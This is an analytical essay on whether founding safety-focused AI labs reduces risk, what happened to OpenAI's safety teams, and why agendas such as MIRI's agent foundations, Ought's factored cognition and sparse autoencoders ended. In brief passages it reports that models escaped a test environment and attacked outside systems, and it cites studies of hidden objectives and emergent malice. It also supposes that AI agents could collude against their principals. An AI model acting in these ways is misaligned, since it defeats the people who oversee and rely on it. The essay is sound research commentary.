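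The lab's commercial success is evidence about only one of these numbers, its chance of being first. If that chance rises to 50%, the overall risk falls to 15%, and the lab can add up to 5 percentage points of risk through hurry before it does more harm than good. But a stronger competitor probably also causes more hurry, and its sales figures don't measure how much safer it is than its rivals.

### Six labs with a safety mission

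People usually have Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind in mind when they discuss this strategy. At least three other organisations set out to build advanced AI, or do frontier research, with safety as a founding aim.

| Lab | Founding promise | Intended protection | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (2000) | Build a safe advanced AI | Nonprofit status | Gave up building AI; now MIRI, which works on communications and policy |
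| DeepMind (2010) | Build general AI and use it to benefit humanity | An ethics board, promised when Google bought the lab in 2014 | Failed to win more independence in talks that ended in 2021; now builds Google's Gemini models |
| OpenAI (2015) | Build safe AI and spread its benefits widely | Control by a nonprofit | Added a for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured in 2025; the nonprofit still controls the company |
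| Anthropic (2021) | Do safety research on frontier models | Public benefit status, a trust with power to choose directors, and a policy tying development to safeguards | Frontier lab; has loosened the policy; listed in November 2026 |
| Conjecture (2022) | Do alignment research as a company | Founders' control and a secrecy policy for dangerous findings | Still thought to be active in 2025, but with no public technical safety work that year |
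| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Build safe superintelligence and sell nothing else first | No products, and so less commercial pressure | Valued at $32 billion in 2025; one of its three founders left for Meta; no product by the end of that year |

Half of these labs reached the frontier, which would be an extraordinary success rate for start-ups, but these are the labs that people remember. Open Philanthropy (2017) named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies that best combined top researchers with an explicit aim of building transformative AI, and thought a third, Vicarious, might also qualify. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022 for its robotics business, and few people in AI safety mention it now. Vicarious wasn't founded for safety reasons, but a safety-minded lab with the same history would be just as easy to forget.

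Founding a frontier lab is very risky, so the labs that visibly succeed will make the average result look better than it is, as in the earlier example of cautious and risky organisations. Finding the forgotten labs would correct our estimate of the odds of commercial success, but it wouldn't settle whether founding them makes the world safer.

Suppose safety-minded people start ten labs. Eight close without affecting the risk of catastrophe, and two reach the frontier. If each of those two lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, starting a lab lowers it by 0.2 points on average. If each raises it by 1 point, starting a lab raises it by 0.2 points on average. Counting the eight failures makes the average effect smaller, but it doesn't change whether starting labs raises or lowers the risk.

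In an ordinary industry, the worst results are mostly among companies that closed, and the owners bear much of the loss. An AI lab that closes early mainly wastes its investors' money and its staff's time, but the labs that survive could do the most damage, and that damage would fall largely on people who don't own shares in them.

All three labs that reached the frontier also gave up part of the protection they started with or hoped for. The most dramatic case was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman's allies have since filled the board. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement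 when it restructured.

Commercial pressure may have worn these protections down. But a lab that refused every compromise might have fallen behind, and then it wouldn't be among the three. Someone who studies only frontier labs can't tell whether safety-minded founders usually compromise or the ones who don't usually fall behind. Safe Superintelligence could become a useful comparison, because it has tried to stay out of the market.

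### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy made an early bet on the same strategy when it funded OpenAI. It gave $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance with another member. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. It said the case for the grant depended more on what it could achieve through the partnership than on the work the money would fund.

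Open Philanthropy's main reason was its forecast that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. This proved a very good forecast of OpenAI's importance, but it doesn't follow that the board seat changed what OpenAI did.

Critics doubted the bargain from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else, which he thought was the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety.

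A later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, supports part of his reasoning. One reply says Altman was relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined, and that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. If so, the money did little to speed up AI, but it probably didn't buy much leverage either. The same reply says Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the leadership to think about them. It adds that a board member's influence is hard to establish, and that the law might limit what anyone can disclose.

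Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. These ties are one more reason not to treat the success of OpenAI and Anthropic as independent evidence, though they were not necessarily improper.

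### What became of OpenAI's safety teams?

OpenAI is the best-documented case of what can happen to safety work inside a successful lab. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

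*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received the computing power it was promised, citing people familiar with the team's work. Quartz, drawing on the same reporting, says that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

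OpenAI could answer that the promise covered four years and the team lasted ten months, but that wouldn't explain the refused requests. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total quadrupled every year, that amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027.

Several other safety teams have ended or moved since then.

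| Team | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | It ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Still exists | Its head left in July 2026, and it now reports to a vice-president of research and safety |
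| Preparedness | From 2023; present status disputed | OpenAI divided its work by subject among senior staff |

The list makes OpenAI's record look worse in some ways than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. But according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote the company's mission, whereas Superalignment was meant to solve a technical problem with a fifth of the company's computers. OpenAI probably lost little safety research by closing Mission Alignment.

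The last case is a dispute about words as much as facts. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all report to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that different people are now responsible for different risks, but Constantin worries that no single team sees all of them together.

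OpenAI says it is bringing safety work closer to the people who build the models. CTech reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the change to Preparedness "deeper integration". The company's chief research officer had said in July that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions. The argument is reasonable, since a separate team may see a model only when it is nearly ready for release. Critics answer that people who report to the head of research will find it harder to delay a launch. Outsiders could judge between these views if OpenAI published how many launches its safety staff delayed or changed before and after July 2026.

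The number of dissolved teams is also a poor measure of how much safety work goes on. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety and that other teams have continued some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness research, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. But a safety headcount may include people who stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers, so it could grow while the group most worried about losing control of AI shrank. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half the people working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left by August 2024.

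### Did safety researchers start the race?

A harsher criticism is that safety-minded people made AI advance faster. Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that safety-minded people at all three leading labs did much of the work that made today's chatbots possible. He includes himself in the criticism.

Dario Amodei says he pushed to build larger language models at OpenAI partly because he thought alignment research needed them. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Another group, including several researchers motivated by alignment, built WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. One justification was that this would make models more honest. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

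DeepMind's leaders had expected progress to come from agents in game-like virtual worlds, and paid little attention to the first GPT models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had moved there from OpenAI, helped start its first large language model in 2020. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said he had not expected this kind of training to work, but later thought a real chatbot needed it.

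Anthropic's first paper proposed studying alignment by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that the researchers had to create the assistant before they could align it. He finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly.

Some of this rests on Ngo's memory and private conversations, and he withdrew one charge against Amodei after seeing more evidence. The broad sequence of projects is public, though, and hard to dispute. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and that the field failed to hold them to account. He also thinks the field wrongly took Christiano's good predictions about how AI would develop as support for the whole strategy of OpenAI, where Christiano worked.

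The usual defence is that someone else would have built the same systems anyway. Ngo replies that the most likely "someone else" was another lab full of safety-minded people using the same excuse. Suppose any one of three labs can start a race by building a large chatbot. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would change nothing. If all three accept this argument, they race, although they could have prevented or delayed the race by holding back together. Ngo therefore suggests that people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone likely to reason the same way.

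Google's main AI division, which had no safety mission, had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely when ChatGPT appeared. This supports both sides to some extent, since the technology existed outside the safety-minded labs but Google was in no hurry to sell it. The journalist Karen Hao has argued that only OpenAI could have started the race to build ever larger models. Even Ngo thinks this goes too far, because computers keep getting cheaper and someone would eventually have built large language models. The disagreement is about how much later that would have been, and whether anyone would have used the extra time well.

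Some researchers argued for building better models early. If AI methods lagged far behind the available hardware, they said, someone could later catch up in a sudden and dangerous leap. Early progress would use up this "overhang" and make later progress smoother. Altman made a version of this argument, but Ngo stopped believing him when he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware. The argument has also weakened because many of the same people now think AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. If they are right, the early work brought that rapid self-improvement closer.

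### What the labs can say in reply

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check, replied to Ngo in the comments. He agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. He also accepted that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable, but thought this was unavoidable. Many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults, so almost any method that makes a model do what people intend will help sell it.

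He thought the more important question was whether the harm outweighed the good, and that Ngo had assumed the answer. Current models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. He credited some of this to the decision to build AI from language models, and thought safety work had made each generation somewhat less likely to sabotage research or seek control. Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck. Neither could say how models would behave if safety researchers had stayed away from the labs.

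Defenders of building frontier labs also point to Anthropic's published research. Ngo himself admires some of it, especially the early work by Olah's team on what happens inside a model. But a lab publishes only a selection of what it knows. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people would take on. Another former researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its dangers.

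If half of a lab's findings are worrying, and it publishes 90% of the reassuring ones but only 30% of the worrying ones, three-quarters of the findings outsiders read will be reassuring. Commercial secrecy can also keep useful safety work from rivals. The head of the oversight team says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work involves Anthropic's private training methods or would make competitors' models more valuable. He thinks a good test of his motives is whether he would want every developer to have his results. By that test, unpublished safety work is a weaker argument for building a lab than published safety work.

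Anthropic has clearly affected what other companies promise. In 2023 it adopted a policy that tied further development to safety tests, and OpenAI, DeepMind and others followed with their own. According to the second part of *Have we already lost?*, whose author helped write the original proposal for such policies, most of the later policies were much less strict, and many didn't mention withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since made its own policy substantially less strict than the proposal.

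This is at best a partial success for the strategy. A weak policy may be better than none, and the voluntary policies probably made it easier for California to pass a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. But the plan was for companies to stop when their models became dangerous. If they loosen the rules as that point approaches, Anthropic will have had less influence than the spread of written policies suggests.

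The same author thinks Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, after adjusting for skill, and that AI safety barely exists independently of the company. Commenters called this an exaggeration, particularly for policy and public opinion, though one found it plausible for technical work. Concentrating talent at Anthropic would make sense if the company's success is the best hope of making AI safe. It would also make a mistaken strategy harder to discover, because the people best able to judge it would mostly be working for the company.

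### Restraint leaves few traces

A group that decides not to build something usually gets no attention for it, unlike a lab that goes ahead. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group described an example in reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed giving language models space to work through problems and surrounding them with software that would help them act on their own. The members thought these ideas would make AI more capable, so they didn't write them up and continued their theoretical work.

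The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. A member summed this up as "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". If the group had published the ideas, it might have become larger and more famous, and people might now cite it as proof that safety groups should work close to the frontier.

Restraint is hard to reward fairly, because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet. Having an idea is also much easier than making it work, so a group that held back may have prevented very little. Still, cases of restraint are underrepresented in the evidence, and a list of closed organisations can't correct that. The visible record includes people who joined labs and did well, but hardly any who turned down the same jobs.

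Even the people the field admires for leaving a lab had to join one first. Daniel Kokotajlo became well known for quitting OpenAI and warning about the company. The same commenter pointed out that if Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted, he might never have joined, and then few people would have heard of him. Working at a lab may be a good way to gain influence, but we can't tell from his case how many people join with the same intentions and gradually come to share their employer's views.

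### Evidence that could settle the argument

Christiano is now testing the inside strategy again. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) puts the risk from AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could help a great deal if it did better. A former OpenAI researcher resigned from Constellation in protest, fearing that Christiano would no longer speak honestly about OpenAI.

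Christiano's committee has real formal authority. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and says the committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. According to a commenter on Christiano's statement, an agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Another commenter objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, before any release. Nine people also sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, which limits the foundation's independence.

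Decisions that set a lab back would be better evidence than formal powers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its safeguards. But an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, so OpenAI was reacting to an embarrassing failure and may have had little choice. If a lab gave up a lead before an accident forced it to, and its rivals then slowed down too, that would strongly support the case for having safety-minded people at the frontier. If the rivals overtook it instead, the evidence would favor the critics.

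It would also help if people wrote down in advance what would change their minds. Ngo thinks Anthropic would have been easier to judge if Amodei had said publicly that he intended not to advance the frontier, because others could then have responded when the company began advancing it. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2017, when it listed the questions it would ask about its grant to OpenAI, including whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Anyone who founds or funds a lab could publish a similar list, with dates, and include the company's size only if they think growth itself makes the world safer.

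## Did the abandoned agendas fail because they were wrong?

Some of the people McLean interviewed for FAR.AI, a research organisation, counted MIRI's theoretical work among the field's mistakes. People often conclude that researchers should run experiments instead, but whether this follows depends on why the work stopped. An agenda can end because someone refuted it, it was too slow, it lost its funding or something else overtook it. Sometimes the record isn't enough to tell which.

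### Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it. Nate Soares (2018), who was then running MIRI, described the aim in *2018 Update* as "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He didn't expect the answers to show directly how to build a safe AI. MIRI compared its work to discovering Newtonian mechanics before trying to land on the Moon.

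Their best-known result came two years later in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove or disprove. Most people would give about a 10% chance that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

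Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market with a share in every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits. Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for every distant digit of π. A trader who sells one share for each digit takes in 20 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten. The average profit is 10 cents a share, so the total grows without limit as the trader sells more shares. To prevent this, the price has to move towards 10 cents.

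They proved that a computer program can set such prices. Yuan (2016) introduced the result to mathematicians in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, and a reader explained the construction in the comments. The program combines all the fast traders into one giant trader, then looks for prices at which the giant trader would not bet. Those prices always exist because the rules make traders change their bets gradually as prices change. Since the giant trader never bets, it can't win, so none of the traders inside it can win without limit.

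This was an advance on an old problem, but Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to pick out the questions worth working on, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. Soares admitted two years later that people who build AI had no use for it. He valued it because nobody had previously managed to write down a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts.

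Another MIRI result concerns cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains how this changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates.

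Löb's theorem, a 1950s result in mathematical logic, shows that the two FairBots do cooperate. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P existed, each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that won't cooperate with it, provided the system proves only true statements about the programs.

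In a September 2026 survey, Levine invites mathematicians to work on both results. AI agents that do business with each other may be able to inspect each other's code, and they might then cooperate in ways people can't, including against the people they work for. Other researchers have used the proof checker Lean to verify cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Nobody has worked out in detail how long the proofs have to be, which matters for any program with limited time to search for them. In a rival approach, each program runs the other's code instead of looking for proofs, and its supporters think this is more robust. People are still working on these problems, though the work is mostly theoretical.

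### The research MIRI kept to itself

In 2017 MIRI began another line of research, and in 2018 it announced that most of its results would stay private by default. MIRI ran this work in parallel with agent foundations, and people often confuse the two, but the new work was much closer to engineering. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and looked for a way to build AI that would be easier to understand than systems produced by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

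Soares gave several reasons for keeping the research private. An insight about how to make AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI. Researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas wouldn't be shared, and writing for outsiders took time. He expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism. But he was optimistic about the research, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

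Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because they thought they were moving too slowly for the time available. He couldn't tell whether they had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few stayed to try to rescue the project.

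Outsiders have never seen MIRI's undisclosed research, so they can't tell why it failed. If the theory was wrong, other people should avoid it, but if MIRI carried out the work badly, somebody else might do better. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told McLean that some safety researchers, including MIRI's, had been too secretive. Secrecy might be a sign of weak results, the argument went, because secret work gets little outside criticism and people with impressive results are tempted to share them.

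Although the 2020 statement wasn't about agent foundations, it listed new public work in that tradition, including Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Some readers still took the statement to mean that MIRI was giving up agent foundations, and MIRI's staff had to correct them.

The 2020 failure is an awkward example for anyone arguing that theory doesn't work, because the project that failed was the one that involved writing and testing software. But it didn't study existing AI models, as experimental work does today, and Soares said that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably be unexcited by the new work too. The failure is therefore some evidence against the outlook that the project shared with the mathematical work, but little evidence about the mathematics itself.

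In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Given those dates, it's unclear whether this was the line of research that began in 2017. An employee's praise for an old team isn't strong evidence, but it shows that at least one person at MIRI didn't regard all its research as a failure.

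### Too slow is different from wrong

Agent foundations ended at MIRI in June 2024, when the team left to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. Vermeer (2024) wrote in *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* that alignment research at MIRI and in the larger field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI now wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. It still had money, and expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

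Whether an agenda is too slow depends on the deadline as well as the idea. Suppose an agenda has a 2% chance each year of solving its problem. Its chance of succeeding is 17% within nine years (1 − 0.98⁹) and 64% within 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Someone who expects dangerous AI in nine years might drop the agenda while someone who expects it in 50 years keeps it, even if they agree about the agenda's merits.

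MIRI's reason also doesn't favour experiments. Its leaders were pessimistic about most other people's proposals in 2020, and by 2024 they thought the whole field would probably be too late. It would be inconsistent to accept MIRI's pessimism about its own theory as expert testimony but ignore its equal pessimism about everyone else's experiments.

MIRI did, however, judge agent foundations more harshly than some other work. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024), a MIRI staff member said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it. Another commenter found this puzzling because, if MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, people would need something to do with the extra time, and agent foundations looked like a good candidate.

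The team then had trouble finding money. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's removal, and later spent time applying for jobs and grants. Supporters set up an organisation to raise money for several former members but, according to a comment on the newsletter, it received only relatively small amounts. One person who had drafted an open letter against the decision changed their mind after talking to the team, and thought the team would be better off without an employer that had lost hope in its work.

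The people who had sponsored agent foundations judged it too slow, and it was underfunded afterwards. Nobody refuted it, but that is a weak defence, because a programme whose results are so far from use gives people few opportunities to refute it. After ten years, its supporters could point to good theorems, but not to an AI system that was safer because of them.

### Factored cognition at Ought

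Ought was a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, the idea that a group of people can solve a hard problem when each of them sees only a small piece of it. If this works, it could help people supervise AI. Someone who can't judge a long, difficult answer may still be able to judge one short step of it, and enough of these small judgements might add up to a reliable check on a system that nobody could check alone. Several AI safety proposals, including debate between AI systems, rely on some version of this idea.

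Ought tested the idea on people because the language models of the time were too weak. According to *Progress update October 2019*, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments. Judges could read only 650 characters. By then, Ought had switched from asking participants to produce answers piece by piece to asking them to evaluate an expert's answers that way. It had also tried to get language models to split up questions, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions about facts on the web.

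In the main published experiment, *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (Ought, 2020), Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Evaluations of the claim alone were no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones. Evaluations that included one or two levels of supporting argument did better, often because someone noticed an implausible step in the argument for a false claim.

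The method worked to some extent, but participants disagreed a lot about whether particular steps were valid, which made the method fragile even for short arguments. Ought described its analysis as exploratory.

Disagreement matters because small errors accumulate. Suppose each participant judges a step correctly 90% of the time. A sound argument with ten steps passes every check with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, so participants would reject most sound arguments of that length. If three participants judge each step and the majority wins, accuracy per step rises to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, and the sound argument passes about 75% of the time. This only works if the three make their mistakes independently. If all three misjudge a step because none of them has seen the review, asking more people won't help. Much of the dispute about factored cognition concerns how often missing context causes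 this kind of shared mistake, and testing with film reviews could resolve only a small part of it.

According to its list of publications, Ought next raised $3.8 million in donations, turned to forecasting and then built Elicit, which finds and summarises academic papers. The staff said that choosing suitable tasks for pure research had been hard, and that a product gave them better feedback. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

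Ought didn't present this as giving up. *Ought's theory of change* describes Elicit as a system built from steps that people can understand, in which people supervise the reasoning process and not just its outcome. If such a system could compete with ordinary AI, it would be evidence that developers don't have to choose between safety and usefulness. Some people in AI safety found the connection hard to see. A reader of Owain Evans's LessWrong post about the film experiment later asked what had happened and what it implied for this family of ideas.

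Ought never published a clear answer, but other researchers tested related ideas. *AMA Ought* lists Jonathan Uesato, then at DeepMind, among the people interested in the machine-learning side. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues trained models to solve school mathematics problems. Models trained only on whether the final answer was right got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback on each step, but they more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. This supports Ought's concern about training on outcomes, but it also suggests that a developer who only wants correct answers has little reason to add feedback on each step. Developers have since relied heavily on rewarding correct final answers.

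Language models superseded the experiments with human participants because splitting tasks among models became cheaper and more relevant. Ought showed that people with very little context can catch some bad arguments. The safety proposals need such people to catch bad arguments from something cleverer than they are. Ought didn't find out whether they could, and that central question is still undecided.

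### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The best candidate for a refuted agenda comes from experimental work on interpretability. A language model's internal activity at any moment consists of long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number is often hard to interpret, apparently because models spread each concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

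‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term measures how much the autoencoder got wrong. S(f) measures how many entries of f are in use, and λ sets how important it is to keep that number low. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will match one concept that a person can recognise. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and when researchers increased its value, the model started to describe itself as the bridge.

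In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The team then tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, and Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds that had not appeared in training. Sparse autoencoders seemed well suited to it. A detector that relied on a feature for harmful intent should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts. The team compared this approach with a linear probe, a simple detector that takes little compute because it only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

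| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| A single feature | Poor, even on the training examples | Poor |
| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Features from an autoencoder trained for chat | Good | Closed about half of the gap |

The linear probe also did worse when the team gave it the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder was losing information relevant to the task. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still found them useful, for example for spotting accidental patterns in bad datasets, and planned to keep them as one tool among several. But it no longer expected them to transform the subject, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

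Other groups got similar results at about the same time, so the evidence does not rest on one task. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should have favoured them, such as very few examples or unreliable labels. Adding the autoencoders' features to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. On the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering what a model writes. Prompting the model worked best for steering.

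Sparse autoencoders have done better in later work where researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the change. Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found the objective, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data, so it's hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed.

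Peng and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation that fits both sets of results. To train a linear probe, researchers need labelled examples of the concept they want to detect. When they have those examples, as the DeepMind team did for harmful intent, they hardly need a sparse autoencoder. It becomes useful when they don't know which concepts matter and so can't train a probe, because it gives them a list of candidate features.

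The experiments nearly refuted the claim that sparse autoencoders beat simple methods at detecting a known concept, but the autoencoders' value for discovering unknown concepts is undecided. Google DeepMind itself released a new set of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, while some interpretability researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons.

### Do experiments succeed where theory failed?

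McLean's study is the best record of the belief that the abandoned agendas failed because they were wrong. Nine of its 17 interviewees thought the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, but they mostly meant the arguments for expecting AI to be dangerous, such as Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Only four made the same complaint about research, and two of those criticised MIRI's use of idealised agents. The complaint was mainly about the past, and Adam Gleave, who agreed with it overall, warned that the field could also rely too little on theory.

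The sample was also skewed, because McLean chose people partly for their seniority and how easy they were to find, and nobody from MIRI took part. People who had spent years on theory might have defended it, or criticized it most harshly because they knew best what had gone wrong. Someone who left the field after a failed experimental project in 2018 would also have been hard to find.

Experimental agendas end too. Ought stopped its experiments with human participants, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and MIRI's software project failed. Of the 22 agendas followed from 2023 to 2025, most of them experimental, between one and six ended. We can't compare failure rates for experimental and theoretical agendas from this evidence, because nobody knows how many theoretical projects people started and the cases here left unusually good records.

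People also seem to draw broader lessons from theoretical failures than from experimental ones. Some concluded that theory doesn't work when agent foundations lost its sponsor. When sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, people concluded that sparse autoencoders had been oversold, but hardly anyone suggested that experiments don't work. This difference may be reasonable, since sparse autoencoders were one of dozens of experimental methods and the rest were doing well. But theory never had dozens of well-funded attempts, so people could easily judge the whole approach by one disappointing programme.

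### The best case for the turn to experiments

Even if experiments fail as often as theory, they usually fail faster and more informatively. The DeepMind team chose a task, compared sparse autoencoders with an alternative that needed less compute, and published a negative result that other people could check. Sparse autoencoders had been popular for less than two years by then. Agent foundations had no such test, and after a decade even its sponsors could say only that it was taking too long.

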